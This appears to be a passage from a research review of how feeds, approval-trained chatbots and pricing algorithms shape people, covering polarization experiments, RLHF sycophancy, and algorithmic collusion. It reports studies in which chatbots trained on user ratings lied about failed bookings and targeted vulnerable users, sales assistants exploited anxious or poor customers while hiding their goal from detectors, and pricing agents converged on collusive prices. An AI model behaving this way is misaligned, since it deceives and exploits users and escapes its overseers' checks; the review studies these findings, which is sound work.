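Most of these experiments changed which side people heard from, but *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes one that changed how much hostility they saw. The ten-day experiment included 1,256 X users and took place before the 2024 US election. A language model identified political posts that expressed several kinds of partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political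 violence, and a browser extension moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

After a week of altered feeds, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X. The estimates are imprecise, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert argues that the result helps to reconcile the earlier studies, because hostility may matter more than ideological exposure. The expert also warns that the heated election and the participants' political feeds may have enlarged the effect.

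In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test. For six months around the same election, 9,386 people used either the normal feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit or one of five alternatives. The changes included promoting posts likely to appeal across party lines and adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by roughly 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades. The effect on the study's polarization index was tiny, about 0.03 standard deviations, and the team found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

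Feeds can therefore change people, but the measured effects are small and depend on what the feed changes. Nearly all of this evidence concerns politics, and little of it bears on whether feeds change people's tastes, habits or ambitions, which Russell's argument also covers.

### Facebook's change of metric in 2018

A ranking algorithm also influences the people who write the posts. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's product teams to stop concentrating on relevant content and help people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to describe what happened next.

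Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. The company said it wanted to improve users' well-being, but it was also worried about a decline in comments and other engagement. After Facebook introduced this scoring, people spent less time on the site, as the company had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved.

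Posts that start arguments also attract comments. The publisher BuzzFeed told Facebook that a post mocking things white people say had received 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the post or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to shift its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that "you use what works".

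These accounts come from people with a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed, for example, had lost traffic after the change. A Facebook spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before the company existed. But publishers and political parties independently described the same pressure, and Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices.

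The algorithm rewarded certain posts, and a Polish party's staff responded by making its messages more negative. This could happen without the algorithm predicting it. Facebook's researchers reported the problem, and in spring 2020 the company removed one of the boosts for widely reshared posts on civic and health topics, after early tests showed that this reduced false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the fix if it significantly reduced the interactions metric. By then Facebook knew about the problem, so "unintended" was a less accurate description of the company's role than of the ranking program's.

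### Why experiments on individual users miss this

Suppose the algorithm affects a user in two ways. It has an effect *a* by choosing posts for that user's own feed, and an effect *b* by changing what everybody on the platform writes. An ordinary user gets both. A user who receives a chronological feed in an experiment escapes *a*, but still reads posts written to succeed under the algorithm. The experiment compares the two:

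(*a* + *b*) − *b* = *a*

An experiment that gives some users a different feed can measure how the feed affects them directly, but it misses the feed's effect on what parties post, however large that effect is. If researchers had given some Polish users chronological feeds in 2019, both those users and the control group would still have seen a party whose posts were 80% negative, so the comparison would have missed the change in the party's posts.

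Economists call *b* a general equilibrium effect, and Milli and colleagues note that the Meta experiment could not capture it. Effects also spread between users through conversation, because someone with a calmer feed still talks to friends whose feeds haven't changed. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarization if a whole platform adopted their rankings, partly because creators would have a reason to write different posts. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and creators might also learn to imitate whatever kinds of posts the new rankings favor.

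To measure *b*, researchers would need to change the feed for whole communities and compare them with others, ideally ones they have little contact with. Otherwise they can only compare a platform before and after a change, when much else is changing too. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study that made this kind of before-and-after comparison and found a shift in favour of local Republican parties' posts. The researchers could not say what caused the shift because they had no access to the algorithm.

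### Do changed users improve the score?

The effects described so far do not establish Russell's explanation, because a ranker that only matches posts to people's present tastes could produce all of them. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether the user would engage with each one in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. Those predictions do not require a forecast of the user's later opinions. However, platforms also compare versions of their algorithms by how well each retains users, and this selection can favour versions that change people, as in Krueger's simulations.

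If hostile users raised the score, making them less hostile should reduce engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, reposts or likes, although most differences were in the expected direction. Hostile political posts also received no more engagement than moderate political ones. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative feeds reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. In Liu and colleagues' work, slanted recommendations increased viewing by 7.3 minutes in one group of moderates and reduced it by 4.9 minutes in another.

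None of this refutes Russell, because the experiments changed both the posts people saw and the people themselves. On X, the algorithm shifted opinions and increased engagement, but the posts it showed had also received nearly five times as many likes on average, so people may have stayed simply because the posts were more popular.

A company could separate the two explanations by giving groups of users different feeds for a year, then moving everyone to the same ranker and checking which group's clicks the ranker predicted best. It could also repeat its version tests with context swapping to learn whether the tests were selecting for changed users. None of the experiments here measured whether users had become easier to predict. The field evidence supports large effects on what people see and small effects on what they think. The case for Russell's explanation still rests on theory and simulated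 users.

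## What happens when chatbots are trained or chosen for approval?

Companies that run feeds have to infer from clicks and watch time whether people are happy, but companies that run chatbots can ask them. ChatGPT and Claude have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Meta AI users can put a heart on a reply. These ratings are closer to what people care about than watch time is, but they are still a proxy, because an answer that pleases someone today may serve them badly in the following months.

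### From ratings to a training signal

Companies usually turn ratings into training in two steps. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and engineers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict their choices. In the standard version, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

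Second, the engineers adjust the chatbot to give high-scoring answers more often, without letting its behavior change too much. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this procedure makes a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the optimisation pressure, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer, the chatbot initially agrees 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correction. Agreement rises to 40% when *β* is 1 and to 65% when *β* is 2. A chatbot that initially agreed only 1% of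 the time would still agree less than 3% of the time when *β* is 1, so firm knowledge of the right answer gives some protection.

The bias in the scores comes from the people who compare answers. It depends on the average log-odds that they prefer agreement to correction, so strong preferences count for more than mild ones. For example, if they favour agreement 55% of the time on nine pairs of answers but only 5% of the time on a tenth, the average favours correction.

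Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the models gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. Generating many answers and keeping the best-scoring one increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. Training alone can explain this result, because the calculation doesn't require the chatbot to predict how the user will react.

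### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Users rate their own conversations, whereas paid raters usually have no stake in the ones they judge. Users often give their ratings before they know how the advice turned out, and they can't always see what the chatbot did. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on what happens when a chatbot learns from such ratings.

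They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used language models to play the users. In each round they trained the chatbot towards answers that earned a thumbs-up and away from answers that earned a thumbs-down. Within a few rounds it had learned several harmful habits:

- When users wanted to take drugs or commit violence, it encouraged them.
- When its booking tool failed, which users could not see, it said that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.
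- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the risks, because the simulated users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and gave better ratings.

It also agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

In these runs, every simulated user gave ratings that a chatbot could exploit. The team then repeated the therapy-style conversations with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot also learned to target users in runs without that cue.

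This makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved test scores but hardly reduced the harmful advice, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings but not from steering users away from making them, which the filter often missed.

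The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but it leaves open whether the resulting model plans it. When they let a trained model write private notes before answering, the notes sometimes described manipulating the user, usually for the user's supposed benefit. This resembles intent, but the training had not involved such notes, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer. A model can also learn to treat one kind of user differently without predicting how its answer will affect them.

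The larger doubt is whether real users give ratings like these. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic, but argue that the effect would occur even if only a small minority of users gave such feedback.

### Hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions from real users. Users put a heart on only about one in a thousand of Meta AI's messages, but hearts predicted retention. Users whose share of messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

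The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a low weight on hearts increased them by 9.7%, and a higher weight increased them by 28%, from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the low weight and 16% with the higher one. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

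The chatbot also began saying goodbye too much. People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the more strongly trained version, which in one case kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. A system planning how to win hearts would have little reason to do that. The chatbot seems to have learned a phrase that went with hearts in the training data. Ending conversations early also doesn't help a company that wants people to stay.

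The same reward model can also influence which version a company releases. The model's predictions for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts, and Han and colleagues recommend using it, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user approval affected both the training of an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the decision to release it. The update, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

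The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the company gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. By Sunday it had seen enough of the new version's behaviour to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and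 put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

Neither statement suggests that the model planned to make people dependent on it. Training produced the behaviour, and managers released the model because the users who tried it approved. OpenAI noticed within days because the change was abrupt and obvious. It has since promised to block releases over concerns about how a model behaves, even when user tests look good. That promise matters more for gradual changes that users enjoy.

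### Do people prefer a chatbot that takes their side?

Sycophancy could spread even if no company trained its chatbot on ratings, provided customers preferred sycophantic chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When Reddit users had voted that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

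In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. On seven-point scales, those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also scored its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

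The experiment suggests that users have a motive to choose the more sycophantic product, but participants did not choose between products. Each person talked to one chatbot and reported what they intended to do. Meta's link between hearts and retention also suggests that users would favor such a product, although people who give hearts may be those who already liked the product.

### Competing for an audience

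A chatbot that flatters is flattering its own user, but businesses and politicians also use language models to win over other people. To study this, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

For each item, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winner. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

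The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50 percentage points. The other rows show the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales: gain** | +0.5 | +5.9 |
| Misrepresents the product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| **Elections: gain** | +3.0 | +4.9 |
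| Disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| **Social media: gain** | +7.5 | +2.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Encourages harmful behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates of harm rose. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Some errors were small, such as a post that gave a death toll of 80 when the article said at least 78.

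The paper's best-known figures sound more dramatic than the results in its table. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

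Greater success did not always come with less accuracy. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more customers, so part of the drop in accuracy may be a side effect of further training rather than something the audience rewarded.

El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people preferred the false ones. Selection during training explains the results without planning. However, the models wrote out their thoughts before each message, and training also reinforced the thoughts that led to winning messages, so planning could have developed. The checks for harm covered only the finished messages, so they can't show whether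 it did.

### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

Experiments can show how approval might affect a chatbot, but not how often people's use of chatbots goes wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happened in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to classify the conversations and summarise groups of them.

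They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the team mainly measured the potential for each of these:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude confirms a user's belief that intelligence agencies are following them.
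- **Value judgement distortion:** a user asks Claude for a verdict on whether a partner is a bad person, and accepts it.
- **Action distortion:** a user has Claude write their messages to a romantic interest and sends them word for word.

The most common kind of severe potential, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

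Potential for harm does not always lead to harm. A patient who relies on a doctor's judgement could be misled, but may receive excellent advice. The team looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

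Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since people who later regret something may never return to tell the chatbot. But classification errors could make them too high. Although the classifier was within one severity level of human raters in over 95% of cases, a few misclassified conversations make a large difference when a category contains fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

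To study trends and approval, the team used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Approval was below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it.

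The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The cause is unknown. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise was gradual. Conversations about sensitive topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models made fewer ordinary mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may have fallen, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the sample.

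Much of the influence in these conversations began with users, who asked Claude for verdicts and scripts and seldom pushed back on what it supplied. Reality distortion came mostly from Claude endorsing what users already believed, and seldom from Claude inventing facts. The study offers no evidence that Claude planned to make anyone dependent, and it does not measure whether people lost influence over institutions.

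To see whether training on approval encouraged these answers, the team tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses. Choosing the answer it scored highest from as many as 32 did not much change how common such responses were. Selecting by raw thumbs-up ratings would probably have made them more common. Anthropic had trained its preference model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which removed most of that pressure but did not discourage disempowering responses. Companies also now train chatbots on examples generated from written principles, so ratings are only one of several influences.

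### When a business gives the chatbot a sales goal

In all these cases the chatbot's influence was a by-product of seeking approval. A business can also tell a chatbot to steer its customers. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. They recorded which of two options each model recommended without being told to favor either, then instructed it to get the customer to take the other.

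In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the business's option. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that did so rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the models exploited weakness by comparing customers who mentioned a problem with otherwise similar customers who said the opposite. The sales goal made replies more likely to use a customer's situation to persuade them. This increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for people short of money than for people with plenty, and 6.7 points larger for anxious people than for calm ones. Customers who said they knew little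 about the subject were exploited slightly less than knowledgeable ones, and loneliness made no difference.

In the tests behind these figures, the business supplied the goal, and the instruction named only the option to sell. The models adapted the argument to the customer on their own. This is closer to planning than anything in the approval experiments, but a reply that mentions someone's anxiety does not prove that the model worked out what effect this would have. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the business's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instructions, so this behaviour is not inevitable.

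The customers were simulated, so the study measured what the assistants wrote, not what people bought. In an earlier experiment that Jiang and colleagues cite, advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds that people chose the worse option five- to eightfold, yet people still rated them as helpful. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the business or the model is responsible for an exploitative sales pitch. Detectors trained on replies with an openly stated sales goal identified such pitches with 79% accuracy from the reply alone. But when the business told the assistant to hide its goal, the detectors did little better than chance at telling whether a pitch came from the business's instructions or the model's own habits.

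## Can pricing algorithms raise prices together without agreeing to?

The systems described so far influence their users. Pricing software can also affect people through how rival sellers' programs respond to each other. Suppose two shops each tell a program to maximise the shop's profit. If both programs settle on high prices, customers pay more, even though neither shop asked for coordination and the programs never communicated. Economists can measure this harm more easily than a change in beliefs because it appears in prices.

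### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each program sold a slightly different product that cost 1 to make. In each round, both chose one of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97 at the same time. Customers could buy from either seller or from neither, and the share who bought from seller 1 was

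e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

The programs did not know this formula. Each remembered only the two prices from the previous round, which allows 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and kept a table that estimated the long-run value of each price in each situation. After every round it revised one entry. In the main experiment the rule was:

new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (this round's profit + 0.95 × best value available next round)

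At first the programs picked prices at random. They gradually experimented less and chose the price with the highest estimate more often. A session normally ended when neither program had changed its preferred prices for 100,000 rounds.

Two benchmarks help to interpret the results. At a price of about 1.47, neither seller could earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. If the units are dollars and there are 1,000 potential customers, each seller earns $222.9 a round at the competitive price and $337.5 at the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues measure where profits fall between the two:

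profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If both sellers charge $1.78, one of the most common outcomes, each earns $323.0, and the profit gain is (323.0 − 222.9) / (337.5 − 222.9), or about 87%. The average gain was 85% in the main experiment and ranged from 70% to 90% depending on how the programs learned. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

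### After a price cut

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one round, then let it follow its own rules again. The rival typically cut its price in response, and both prices climbed back within about five to seven rounds.

In the dollar example, a seller that drops from $1.78 to $1.58 earns about $355 in that round, a gain of $32. In the next round both sellers charge roughly $1.55 and earn about $254 each, $69 less than before the cut, so the seller that cut its price has already lost more than it gained. Across the main experiment, more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

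Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts. Calvano and colleagues argue that their programs learned to do this. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not retaliate, earned little more than the competitive profit. When programs gave much less weight to future profits, the gain fell to 16%. Both results are roughly what the theory of collusion predicts.

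### Punishment or failed learning?

High prices might also persist because the programs never discover that undercutting pays. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found similarly high prices and the same response to a one-round cut. They then stopped the programs from learning and ran further tests:

- They forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival. The rival's price still fell in 960 pairs.
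- They matched each program with a scripted seller that kept its price high until somebody undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it.
- They calculated the best possible plan against each program's fixed rules. On average, it earned 17.5% more than staying with the high prices.

Cutting the price for a single round is unprofitable, but a longer series of price changes planned around the rival's reactions is profitable. The programs stopped experimenting before they found such a series. In about nine pairs out of ten, the two programs' rules led back to the same high prices from any starting point, so the return to high prices after a cut is weak evidence of punishment.

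Calvano and colleagues reported that each program played a best response to the other in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that check covered only one-step changes, whereas their own covered every possible plan. Training five pairs until they met Calvano's stopping rule only reduced the available gain to 10.4%.

Some Q-learning programs learn to punish price cuts. The one that participants could use in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) punished a price cut for one round and then cooperated again. But prices can be high without punishment, and customers pay the same either way. The cause matters more for predicting how long the prices will last, since a cleverer competitor could exploit sellers whose prices were high only because they had failed to learn.

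### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that a cleverer competitor does not always bring prices down. In their model, the first seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which over many rounds earns at least about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The second seller then chooses whatever strategy earns it the most. Prices end up well above the competitive level, even if the second seller ignores the first one's prices and so cannot threaten it.

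Suppose, for example, that two sellers compete for one customer, who buys from the cheaper one. Production costs nothing and the highest allowed price is $1. The second seller sets its price at random, with a 0.37/*p* chance of charging at least *p*, for any *p* between $0.37 and $1. If the first seller charges just under *p*, it sells with probability 0.37/*p* and earns 37 cents on average, whatever *p* is. With a tiny adjustment to these odds, the first seller earns most by charging just under $1, and it learns to do so. The second seller is cheaper 63% of the time and also earns 37 cents on average. The customer therefore pays 74 cents on average, whereas competition would have pushed the price close to zero.

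The proofs guarantee prices of only a small fraction of the monopoly level, but numerical tests by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found prices of at least 74% of that level. Both sellers benefit, so neither has a strong reason to change its strategy. The result depends on the two sellers using different methods. If both use certain common no-regret algorithms, prices in this simple market fall to the competitive level.

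*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) responds with a stricter test that could catch the second seller. For each price a seller charged, the regulator checks whether a different price would have earned more in those same rounds. The second seller fails because whenever it charged 50 cents, it could have charged 90 and still made the sale. High prices cannot last if both sellers pass, and the regulator doesn't need evidence of a threat or intent.

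### Could this happen in a real market?

One obstacle is that the programs learn slowly. In one typical setting, Calvano's programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at five minutes a round. Prices began to rise much earlier, and firms could train their programs in simulations first. But what a program learns with one rival is of little use with another. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, although it recovered fairly quickly as they kept learning.

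The results also depend on design choices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe work by Asker and colleagues in which short-sighted programs reached competitive prices once they also calculated what their other possible prices would have earned. In their own experiments, increasing the number of available prices from 15 to 100 brought average prices much closer to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues still found a 70% profit gain with 100 prices, but they trained the programs until their behavior settled. It is also unclear how much these results apply to commercial software. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most of the experiments use Q-learning, and that there is no evidence that firms commonly set prices with it.

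The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change in real time, so rivals' software can track them. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not see which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as how quickly they reacted to competitors. Well-managed stations might both adopt the software and earn higher margins for other reasons, so the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted.

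Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. In Assad and colleagues' 2021 working paper, margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, when both stations adopted it, and did not change when only one did. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, it should have raised them at these stations too.

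The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests the programs learned it gradually. Stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cuts, but not its increases. However, the study cannot show what the programs learned. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary of the study they co-wrote, note that nobody knows whether competing stations bought the same software. If they did, the supplier could have coordinated their prices, as plaintiffs allege RealPage did with its rent-setting software. The evidence that the software weakened competition is therefore stronger than the evidence that independent algorithms learned to collude.

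### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without a long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars. Each round, an agent received past prices, its own sales and profits, and plans it had written for itself.

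Prices quickly rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. The first produced higher prices and profits close to those of a monopoly. A newer model, GPT-5.2, also reached high prices, even when set to reason at length.

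The agents' plans give some idea of why. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged 3.9 cents more on average for a product that cost $1 to make. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

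These experiments also erased the agent's other notes, so the inserted sentence may not explain the whole effect. Explicit concern about price wars was also rare among the more than 88,000 sentences in the plans. Retaliation was mild. With the instructions that led to the highest prices, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its price by about one cent in the next round.

Results vary widely by model. Lee (2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*) ran markets with four sellers, using inexpensive models with little or no reasoning. When all four sellers used the same model, they earned 79% of the possible gain over competitive profits with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. With GPT they earned none of it, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion, and markets that included Gemini became more collusive.

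Telling models not to collude may not help much. In a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, cited by Lee, a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Models can also divide up a market instead of raising prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models each came to specialise in different products without communicating.

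### Who intends the high price?

A Q-learning seller has a table of values for its own prices. The table does not represent customers' losses or the sellers' combined profit, so the seller cannot plan to increase either. A language model comes closer to intent when it writes a plan to avoid a price war and then sets a higher price because of that plan. It reasons about how its price will affect a rival and how that will affect its own profit, but the harm to customers is still a side effect.

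The shop owners may not intend it either. Fish and colleagues imagine a cautious merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude. When they asked ChatGPT, it answered that it would not. If several merchants rely on such answers, they could all act in good faith and still charge high prices. Each program does what its owner asked, so it can be aligned with its owner's intent while customers pay more.

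That makes it hard to find the problem by examining one seller at a time. The petrol software had no measurable effect on margins in two-station markets until both stations used it, and competition law generally requires an agreement. The seller that leads prices upward also may not benefit most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took more of the sales.

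## Is a system that only predicts or advises safe?

Feeds and pricing programs act on people directly by ordering posts and setting prices. A system could instead answer questions or make forecasts and leave people to decide what to do. Several writers on AI risk have proposed building advanced AI this way, since a system that cannot act seems unable to take control of anything.

A system that only predicts or advises may not be safe, for two reasons. People may give it the power to act because that makes it more useful. Even if they never do, its answers still affect the world through the people who believe them.

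### Tools, oracles and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group working on the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that such AI would have goals. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His example of a "tool AI" is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. Tools and agents both start by calculating from the available data which action would do best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with the alternatives. Karnofsky thought that programmers could usually keep these steps separate, as they do in ordinary software, and that a tool would have no reason to trick its user.

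Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), analysed a similar idea called oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that even an oracle presents considerable challenges. Karnofsky saw an important difference between the two ideas, because he read the work on oracles as describing an agent in a box, with goals it might pursue through its answers. Bostrom later warned that an oracle might manipulate people into asking easy questions, or simplify the world to make its questions easier to answer.

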